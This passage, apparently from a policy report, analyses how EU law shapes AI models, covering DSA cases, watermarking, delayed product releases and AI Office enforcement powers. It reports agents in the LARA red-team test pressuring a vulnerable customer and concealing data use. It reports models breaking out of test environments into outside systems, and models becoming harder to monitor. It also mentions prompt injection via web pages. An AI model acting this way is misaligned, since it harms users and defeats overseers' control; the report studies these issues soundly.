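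The case may take a long time. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The decision concerned X's sale of blue ticks to users it had not properly verified, its archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to its data, not Grok. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct these breaches (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Musk is trying to overturn the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will join the challenge.

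The investigation behind the fine took two years. The Commission had still not decided the Grok case in early December 2026, and at the same pace it would decide it in January 2028. xAI will probably have replaced its image model several times by then, so the decision may matter more as guidance on future features. Vergnolle wants it to establish that platforms must cover built-in services in their risk reports.

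### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. User numbers were not in doubt, since OpenAI had reported 120.4 million users of its search feature in the EU while the Commission was still considering the designation, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. The harder question was whether a chatbot could be a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall arguing that it could in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to get access to the web.

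The Commission could also have tried to treat ChatGPT as a platform. Platforms have a "safe harbour" that protects them from liability for other people's content that they host. The Next Web explains that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are someone else's content, which would have benefited OpenAI.

A drawback of the search label is that it covers the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information but not those that converse. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the duties as applying to the search function. If they are right, OpenAI must assess the risk that ChatGPT misleads voters when it looks up polling stations, but perhaps not the risk that it encourages an eating disorder in a long conversation without any search. Böswald, in the analysis that Uuk summarises, takes a wider view and treats the DSA as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design, functioning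 and use, including risks to minors. The difference matters for post-training because filters handle conversational harms worst.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

The DSA doesn't cover how models are built, but Böswald argues that it and the AI Act can support each other. OpenAI's AI Act documentation for a model can inform its DSA assessment of ChatGPT but can't replace that assessment. For instance, if pre-release tests showed that a model was unusually good at changing people's political opinions, the Commission could ask why OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT rated the risk to elections as low. Different teams in the Commission currently enforce the two laws, and Böswald wants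 them to connect their risk assessments and use a common risk matrix.

That would be a sensible improvement, and it might help regulators notice that a problem began in training. But the DSA team still couldn't order a different training method. Only the AI Office could try that, under the AI Act, which also gives the company a lot of freedom in choosing its safeguards.

### Marking generated content

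Two rules in the AI Act come closer to regulating the model than the DSA does. The first, Article 50(2), requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

Developers can mark a picture by attaching a signed record of its origin, which a screenshot doesn't preserve, or by changing the pixels in a pattern too faint to see. Marking text is harder. A model writes by choosing each fragment from a list of likely ones, and a watermark uses a secret key to favour some of them slightly. A detector with the same key counts how often the favoured fragments appear. This works on a long essay but poorly on a short factual answer, where there's little choice of words.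 A thorough paraphrase also removes most of the watermark.

None of these methods requires training, because software adds the mark while the model generates the output or just afterwards. But anyone who runs an open model can delete the marking step, which in the first version of Stable Diffusion meant removing about one line of code. Researchers at Meta showed in 2023 that a developer can instead fine-tune the last part of an image generator so that every picture carries a hidden signature, with no separate step to delete. Further training can weaken such a signature, but an output rule could still lead a developer to change the weights in this way.

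The largest developers began marking AI-generated images worldwide before the European duty to do so applied. Google has put invisible watermarks in its generated images since 2023, and OpenAI began attaching origin records to its images in early 2024. They were responding to worries about deepfakes in many countries, and perhaps to the AI Act, which was then nearing adoption. China has required labels since September 2025, South Korea's AI Basic Act has its own labelling duty, and California passed a law on marking images, sound and video that was due to apply from August 2026. With roughly similar rules in so many large markets, a developer would save almost nothing by leaving images elsewhere unmarked, and no single government deserves much of the credit for worldwide marking.

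Text is a better test of European influence, because California's law doesn't cover it and developers have been reluctant to watermark it. Google watermarks text from its Gemini app. OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but held it back. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that nearly a third of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. A company worried about losing users has a reason to mark text only for Europeans, and it easily could, because the mark is added as the answer is generated. The transition period ended only days ago, so it's too early to say whether or where developers now mark their text.

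### The ban on non-consensual sexual images

The second rule is a direct response to Grok and similar tools. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban outright AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, a percentage more than twice the maximum for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

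The ban covers apps made for undressing people. General image generators can stay on the market if their providers take reasonable measures to stop users from making undressed images of people. This is stricter than the DSA, which required X to assess the danger, because a provider now breaks the law by offering a generator without adequate safeguards. The rule applies whether or not the provider owns a large platform, so it covers the standalone Grok app.

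The law still doesn't say where the safeguards must be. A company that hosts its own generator can rely on filters and could probably limit them to Europe, much as X limited its block on generated images to places with relevant laws. The ban could affect training more for open-weight image models, because their developers can't rely on filters.

Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, although no law required it to. The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained, and within weeks the company released a version with a looser filter. The episode shows that a developer can act on this problem in pretraining, and why it would rather not. Other people can still add sexual images back by training the published model further, so a regulator would have to decide how much of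 this protection is reasonable. No company is publicly known to have changed its training data because of the ban.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another provision and thinks the Commission should first have enforced the DSA vigorously. The complaint is fair on the record so far, but a successful DSA case would have bound only X and other very large services, and most undressing apps are small.

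### Whether agents follow EU law unprompted

Output rules might also influence training less visibly, if developers routinely taught their models to follow European law. Aithos, a foundation that studies how AI systems make decisions, built a tool called LARA that gives some evidence on this. LARA runs a model as an agent in a simulated office or shop, with tools such as email, calendars and customer records, and gives it a task it can complete only by breaking a particular legal provision.

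Another AI system, the auditor, plays the user and supplies realistic tool responses. It pushes the agent towards the violation and can read the agent's private reasoning to find ways past its objections. Three AI judges then compare the whole exchange with the text of the law and pass or fail the agent. Human reviewers, including lawyers, agreed with the judges' first-round verdicts 96.7% of the time.

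Aithos ran more than 3,000 simulations on 12 frontier models, about 25 per model in each of ten scenarios. Four scenarios tested principles of the GDPR, such as collecting no more data than necessary, and six tested provisions of the AI Act. The most compliant model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied with the law 54% of the time, and the least compliant did so 7% of the time. Mistral's model, the only European one, complied 12% of the time. According to MolTrust (2026), a company blog, the public leaderboard had 13 models by 8 June 2026, led by Claude Opus 4.8 at 63%.

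Models did worst on the practices the AI Act bans outright, which they carried out in 80% of runs. In one scenario, an elderly woman living alone asks a customer service agent about a low-battery warning, and the agent has instructions to sell upgrades to every customer. Every model used her worry to press for a sale. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might contribute the extra €13. In another, a manager asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace messages, and every model supplied it.

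The law may not forbid what the models did in these two scenarios. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and €13 is a small sum. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the ban on inferring workers' emotions covers only biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and not the analysis of written text. Every model failed both scenarios every time, so none could have scored above 80% overall if the ten scenarios counted equally. Two other AI Act provisions in the test, on human oversight and on telling people that they are dealing with a machine, were not yet in force when Aithos published its first results.

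Aithos says the scores compare how well models resist pressure and don't predict how often agents break the law in real use. Nobody had told the agents to obey the law, and the auditor was trying to make them fail. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Even so, the results make it unlikely that developers have trained their models specifically to follow European law. A French developer would have had the most reason to do so, but its model scored near the bottom. Claude's lead more likely comes from general training in honesty. In a scenario about a financial app, Claude Opus 4.7 was instructed to hide from a customer which companies received their data. It questioned the instruction, reasoning that it should give "an honest answer at the appropriate level", but still complied in 8% of runs.

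The law gives developers little reason to go further. As Aithos points out, the organisation that provides or deploys an agent is liable when it breaks these rules, and the company that supplied the underlying model is not. Developers that sell their own agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, can be liable, but otherwise the risk falls on customers such as a bank in Milan or a retailer in Lille. Those customers can ask for more law-abiding models, and developers might listen to a large one.

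Training a model to follow EU law everywhere would also make it worse for customers elsewhere. An employer in Texas may lawfully ask for things that an employer in Lille may not, and the model's input often doesn't show which of them is using it. The obvious remedy is to state in the agent's instructions where it operates and which rules apply. Aithos plans to test how much such instructions help. If they help a lot, a developer can sell the same model in both places and leave compliance with EU law to the customer who writes the instructions.

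## Models and features delayed, withheld or limited by region

A company that doesn't want to adapt a product to one country's rules can delay it there for a few months or withhold it permanently. Europeans have waited for many AI products since 2023. Critics of EU regulation cite these delays as a harm caused by the rules, while defenders cite them as a sign that companies take the law seriously. Until mid-2026 both sides relied mostly on anecdotes.

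### How often developers hold models back

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release in the EU and the UK with the release in the United States, so a model counts as delayed if Americans got it first, even if the rest of the world also had to wait. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

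The researchers found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). They count 68 cases in all, so they probably count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. They attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of chips, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

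Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where it concerned training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text models. This is plausible, since a face or a voice identifies a person more directly than most sentences do. Britain and the EU have broadly similar laws, and GovAI attributes their different outcomes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

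Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK, so the other three companies together must have been below the average. The delays seldom affected the best model available. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024 without opening its web app to users there.

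European software companies could use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's developer interface on the same day as American ones, but EU consumers had to wait for the app. The app opened in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and reached the rest of Europe on 14 May 2024, according to Markeviciute's *Consumer waiting game*. EU consumers therefore waited ten months for the app, which offered Opus elsewhere during the last 71 days of that wait. Since European companies already had access to the same model, the delay was not about how Anthropic had trained it.

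Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among the models that the four companies released publicly in the first five months of 2026. Developers had become commercial companies with proper legal departments, and regulators had explained more of what they expected. Either change could explain the decline. GovAI suspects that American national security policy may now be the larger obstacle for Europeans. For example, a US order in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models.

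The study is limited by counting every release equally, whether a flagship or a small variant that few people noticed, and by leaving out Apple and features such as phone assistants. It also provides little evidence about the AI Act's effect, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, but its researchers warned that enforcement might do so later.

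The causes are also inferences, which GovAI calls tentative. If a company blames the GDPR for a delay and newspapers repeat it, the GDPR will appear as the cause in public sources whether or not it was the real reason. The figure of 56 out of 68 is decent evidence that regulation was involved in most cases, but much weaker evidence about what companies would have done if they had wanted to launch on time.

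### Meta's multimodal Llama models

Anybody who accepts Meta's licence can download its Llama models. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal version, which handles images, video and sound as well as text, but not in the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's difficulty was with the GDPR, not the AI Act, which was still being finalised. A month earlier Meta had paused its plan to train on Europeans' posts. It still planned to launch the multimodal model in Britain, where it saw less regulatory uncertainty although the law was nearly identical to the GDPR, and it kept offering its text-only models in the EU.

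Meta's stated reason doesn't quite fit its decision. A dispute about whether Meta may train on Europeans' posts is a reason to leave those posts out, which it was already doing, but less obviously a reason to keep Europeans from using a model trained without them. The dispute may still be relevant because photographs from the rest of the web show Europeans too, and Meta could not have recalled the weights if a regulator had later found the training unlawful. OpenAI, which sold the multimodal GPT-4o in the EU at the time, didn't have that problem. But Meta released its text model in the EU, although that model is full of Europeans' names and raises much the same concern.

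Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 under terms that withheld the licence for its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta kept the clause in Llama 3.3, although that model handles only text, and a user asked on its download page whether Europeans could use it. In April 2025, the clause excluded EU residents and companies from the whole Llama 4 release, because both models that Meta published were multimodal.

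Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* doesn't apply the exclusion to people who merely use a product that contains the model. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the model, such as a tool for reading X-rays, and sell it to EU customers. Staff in the company's EU office may even do the work. A company based in the EU still can't build such a product.

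If Meta was worried that the model might reveal Europeans' personal data, the clause is an odd solution, because the Boston firm's product carries the same risk. The clause makes more sense as a way to limit Meta's exposure to European regulators by having another company answer for the product. It may not achieve that under the Commission's later reading of the AI Act, because Meta expressly permits distribution and use in the EU instead of clearly ruling them out.

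Meta never released the multimodal models in Europe under an ordinary licence, and no European version is publicly known. In May 2025 Meta was able to resume training on Europeans' posts, which removed much of the uncertainty it had complained about, but its FAQ still describes the restriction. Perhaps nobody at Meta saw a reason to revise the terms of ageing models, or the reason for the restriction had changed. ioplus, a Dutch technology site, thought the Llama 4 exclusion was probably about the AI Act, so observers can easily attribute the same clause to different laws.

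### Why a licence barely contains a downloadable model

Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that when Llama 3.2 appeared, the Hugging Face pages offering the multimodal models carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU. The restriction stops casual visitors, but people in the EU can still get the weights by using a virtual private network or by getting a copy from someone outside the EU. The weights are ordinary files that run the same way anywhere.

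Meta also can't see where its downloaded models run. It tells users in its FAQ that once they have downloaded a model, they decide where to run it and Meta has no access to their inputs or the model's outputs. OpenAI could notice that a customer was connecting from Munich and close the account. Meta would have to learn about a copy running there some other way and then sue, which it would presumably have little reason to do, since the user has done it no harm.

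In practice the clause deters users who care about breaching a licence, such as banks, university hospitals and start-ups about to go through investor due diligence. It won't deter hobbyists, and it certainly won't deter fraudsters. For a European regulator this is close to the worst selection of users, because those who remain are the hardest to supervise.

Excluded companies can also use other developers' models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models what happens when a developer withholds its weights, and one of its central points is that this delays users only until they find an adequate substitute from another developer. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no territorial limits. Moonshot, also Chinese, announced the multimodal Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. The paper is about the spread of dangerous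 capabilities and doesn't discuss the EU, but the same reasoning applies there. The Bologna firm lost some months or some quality, but had other models to build on. That made Meta's exclusion less harmful to Europe, and less useful to Meta if it had hoped to get anything in return.

### Apple's assistant and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's dispute with the EU is about access to its platforms, not training data. The DMA requires gatekeepers to give rivals access on equal terms, so if Apple's own assistant can read a user's messages and operate other apps on an iPhone, competing assistants must be able to do so too.

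Apple first delayed AI features in the EU in 2024. Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant functions, launched in the United States that October and reached EU iPhones in March and April 2025. Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties" created by the DMA. EU Mac users could use the features in English well before iPhone users could, and the EU has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's. Apple doesn't seem to have changed the features to get them onto European iPhones. The update that brought them also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so part of the wait may have been for translation.

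Apple similarly withheld live translation for AirPods from EU users when it introduced the feature in September 2025. In a statement that month, Apple (2025) complained that the DMA was forcing "concerning changes" to how it designed products for Europeans. The feature came to the EU that December, after what Apple described as extra engineering work to comply. Apple did change the product in this case, but the change was to how the phone communicates with headphones.

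The third and largest dispute is over Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that Apple announced on 8 June 2026. Apple said the same day that EU users would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones or iPads, nor on watches, which need a paired iPhone. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), European regulators wanted Apple to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", including the power to send messages and make purchases without the user's continuing oversight. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants use the same functions more safely. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

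The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account the next day. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes him as saying the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prevents a company from launching a new product. Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, and granting it would have denied other assistants an equal chance with iPhone users. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Regnier also said Apple had been unable to develop a way of opening the system that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

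The two accounts may well describe the same proposal. If Siri AI arrives first and rivals get equivalent access up to 18 months later, Apple can call that a gradual rollout and the Commission can call it an exemption. They disagree about whether the head start is acceptable. Apple's security argument deserves some weight, since researchers have repeatedly hijacked AI assistants with instructions hidden in a web page or an email. But Siri AI reads web pages and emails too, so Apple is in effect saying that it trusts its own precautions more than other companies'. Apple may be right, but a dominant company would say this either way.

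Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter by video on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the conversation was constructive, but it didn't settle the dispute. In mid-August the Commission published questions and answers that contradicted Apple's version, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). Apple released the year's new software on 14 September without having given a date for Siri AI on European iPhones.

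### What had changed when products arrived

Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, is the clearest case of a product that a regulator altered before launch. Google released it in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but postponed the EU launch after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. By the time Bard launched in the EU in July, Google had added information about how it used people's data and given users more control over it. The regulator had no formal power to approve chatbots, but Google made these changes within weeks because it preferred to launch without a dispute. None of the changes required Google to retrain the model.

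OpenAI's video generator Sora came out in December 2024 but did not reach the EU and the UK until the end of February 2025. In January, Fortune (2025) listed it among the products held back by European regulation. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, took ten months to reach the EU.

| Product | United States | EU | Known changes made for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
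| Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | More information and privacy controls |
| Claude web app | July 2023 | May 2024 | None |
| AI Overviews | May 2024 | March 2025 | None |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Excluded by licence | Never offered on ordinary terms |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | None |
| Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | None |
| AirPods live translation | September 2025 | December 2025 | Engineering work on the phone's software |
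| Siri AI on iPhones | Announced June 2026 | No date given | Apple's proposals rejected |

"None" means that no change is publicly known. A company may have rewritten a privacy notice, finished an impact assessment or adjusted a filter without announcing it, and some of these delays probably did end with such paperwork. Still, most of the delayed products seem to have been much the same as the US versions when they arrived.

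Markeviciute gives three to five months as the typical wait for major technology products. That figure comes from a list of products chosen because they were late, some of them unrelated to AI, so it does not describe releases in general. By GovAI's count, about nine in ten model releases reached the EU on time.

In every row, the company had built the product before the delay began, and in nearly every row it was already selling it elsewhere. The European rule changed where the company offered the product or, in two cases, changed the software around the model. This fails the second condition of the test of influence. Siri AI is the clearest example, because Apple was ready to run it on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones there, and the disagreement did not involve training.

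Withholding a product can even reduce a jurisdiction's influence on the next model. A developer that has given up on European customers for one product has no reason to weigh European preferences when choosing data for its successor. Meta argued that models need European data to reflect the region's language and culture. If so, successive models built without Europeans in mind would probably serve them a little worse each time. A delay could also increase a jurisdiction's influence, if the company cleaned up its data to avoid another. This may have happened, but outsiders would have no way to see it.

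### Why companies hold products back

Companies say they are being careful. They face large fines under laws whose application to AI is unsettled, and a late launch is cheaper than an unlawful one. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, accepts most of this and asks governments to take delays in access into account when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

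CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of slowing their launches to make a political point. There are grounds for this suspicion. In September 2024, the month Llama 3.2 appeared with its EU exclusion, Meta drafted an open letter that more than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson and Spotify. The letter warned that without a more modern GDPR, Europeans would watch others build on technologies they couldn't have. Meta was itself one of the companies withholding those technologies. In *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, Nicolas (2026) found the delay Apple announced in June less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release that came with it, which looked like an early attempt to blame Brussels.

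Other defenders of the rules don't mind the delays. Věra Jourová, the Commissioner who had led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that new technology might come to Europe "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else", and that this was necessary to make sure it did people good. On this view a delay means the law is working, but that is only true if somebody uses the time to improve the product, as Google did with Bard. Waiting ten months for an unchanged search feature has some value because it protects people from the feature's early mistakes, but the law didn't fix those mistakes.

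Caution and pressure are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour and can occur together. A company can be genuinely unsure about the law and also pleased to embarrass the people who wrote it. Some comparisons help distinguish the two.

If uncertainty causes delays, they should decrease as regulators explain the rules. If companies delay releases to pressure legislators, they should do so most when legislators are deciding something. In early 2026, EU governments were negotiating whether to ease the GDPR for AI training, about as good an opportunity for pressure as the industry is likely to get. The four companies in GovAI's dataset withheld no public release at that time. This is probably the best evidence against pressure as a general explanation for late models, though it doesn't cover Apple.

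Apple offered Siri AI on the Mac, which the DMA's duty doesn't cover, so the duty clearly triggered the decision. A company that wanted to punish Europe would have little reason to follow the exact scope of the law. That doesn't mean the decision was unavoidable. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that Apple had offered an EU-specific version, which suggests that the company could build a regional product and was bargaining over how open it had to be.

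If a company's stated reason for withholding a product is the real one, the product should launch once that obstacle is gone. Sora and Apple Intelligence arrived within months, although the laws that commentators blamed had not changed. A new understanding with regulators may explain this, or the laws may never have been the main obstacle. Meta's licence fits the companies' account worst, since the exclusion outlasted the dispute Meta gave as its reason.

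Internal records, such as launch calendars, legal advice and the number of engineers working on a compliant version, would settle most cases quickly. A memo warning of a fine, written before the announcement, would support a company's account, as would evidence that it had tried to build what the regulator wanted. The Commission can demand such documents when it investigates a gatekeeper, but it has published none on Siri AI.

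If another company sells the same thing under the same rule, the rule doesn't forbid it. The Commission has been applying the same DMA duty to Google, and according to Bruegel (2026) it was due to decide by 27 July 2026 on binding measures that would open Android to rival AI assistants. Apple's claim that it had no safe way to comply will look weak if Google opens European phones to other assistants and keeps Gemini's own functions there. The claim will look stronger if Google also starts withdrawing functions, or if criminals begin to take over people's phones through third-party assistants.

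## Enforcement, and the United States' power to push back

For the first year of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the AI Office could do little more than talk to a developer that broke them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to investigate developers, restrict their models and fine them. By early December it had only asked questions. Seven weeks before the Commission gained these powers, the United States had shown that it could cut Europeans off from two frontier models in one evening.

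### The powers, from questions to fines

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The power applies wherever the company is based, and the Commission can fine the company just for refusing to answer, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

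So the request applies even when a developer's training records are in California. But the Commission can't search the offices there, so it would struggle to notice that a dataset was missing from the reply unless somebody inside the company told it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of the three for questions about training.

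If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

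The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's powers when it evaluates a model. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can demand at least as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so the company can't see the test questions and train its next model on them.

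That is a lot of access for a jurisdiction that hosts almost no frontier training. With the weights, an expert could check whether a model recites a particular novel, or how easily someone could undo its safety training. The weights don't contain a list of the training data, so the Commission would still have to ask about that in writing. It may also have trouble finding evaluators. When it appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they have had with developers in at least the past 12 months. That is a sensible precaution, but it will count against many of the most experienced people, because developers are among the main customers for this kind of testing.

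Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider correct a breach of its duties on documentation, copyright or representation. It may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The article doesn't limit these measures to filters, so in principle the Commission could ask a developer to retrain a model without certain virology papers, or without pages whose owners had opted out. This is the closest the Act comes to a power over training.

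In practice the developer will probably get to choose how to reduce a systemic risk. Before making any request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. As with other rules, the developer will usually offer a filter or tighter limits on access rather than retrain the model.

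The same article lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider has to carry this out itself, because the article gives the Commission no way to block a model that runs on servers in Texas. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the provider must appear at first sight to have broken the Act. This could be the Commission's strongest enforcement power, but a company could challenge it in court because Article 93 doesn't mention interim orders, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in the details of a law rather than add to it.

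Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the rules, failing to answer a request properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended, even if the developer has since replaced the model.

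The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is large but not overwhelming for a frontier developer. If EU customers supply a tenth of its revenue, a share chosen for illustration, the fine is less than four months of its European sales. For Anthropic it would be about $1 billion, roughly what a new pretraining run might cost. A developer that thought it had a fair chance of avoiding the fine would therefore have little financial reason to retrain a finished model. Losing the European market would cost far more, but the company itself has to carry out that sanction.

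### What the Commission has done with them

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), they went to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

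Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the questions covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One was whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. The question was pointed because, in July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

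Both companies had already sent documents about these incidents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and followed up with formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The formal requests matter because the Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the answer to such a request is insufficient.

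In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary of reporting by Rapporteur, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question probably comes closest to training, because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and how much that reasoning reveals depends partly on what they reward during reinforcement learning.

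The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing separate proceedings against the two companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would add little to the Commission's investigative powers, since it can use all of them beforehand, but it would mean that the Commission was considering a fine.

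These incidents would make a hard first case because the Act exempts testing before release. Bloomberg's sources think they could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, while lawyers whom Constantin cites doubt that the Act extends to testing at all. The outcome could matter more than any fine. A ruling for the companies by the EU's courts would confirm that a government without frontier training has very little say over what a developer does with a model before selling it, while a ruling for the Commission would apply European rules to work in American laboratories that no European customer sees.

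At the pace of the first DSA case against X, winning a case opened this winter would take until around the turn of 2029. No developer is publicly known to have changed how it trains a model because of the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic may well report that they now contain their models more carefully during tests, but embarrassment over the incidents would have been reason enough for that.

### Staff, critics and the postponed rules

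The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that will use the new powers at 36 people. By either count, the unit has roughly one specialist for each company that received a request in August, and the same people have to read model reports, follow up on incidents and prepare evaluations.

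The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models, and it can call on the Scientific Panel and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the panel's members are advisers serving two-year terms, so they can't replace full-time investigators.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November several civil society groups, joined by two other members of the Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their computing use and test results. This second demand seems more useful, because the Commission already has the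 legal right to check but doesn't have enough people who can.

Uuk also summarises a New York Times investigation that gives tight budgets and worries about competitiveness as other reasons for the slow start. By that account, another reason was that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strongly, because doing so might harm Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow.

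The EU has already retreated on another part of the Act, postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and lending moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These rules bind the companies that make and use such systems, not the developers of the models inside them. But a bank that has to document its lending software will ask its model supplier detailed questions, and a large enough group of such customers might influence how a developer trains. The postponement delays that pressure by more than a year.

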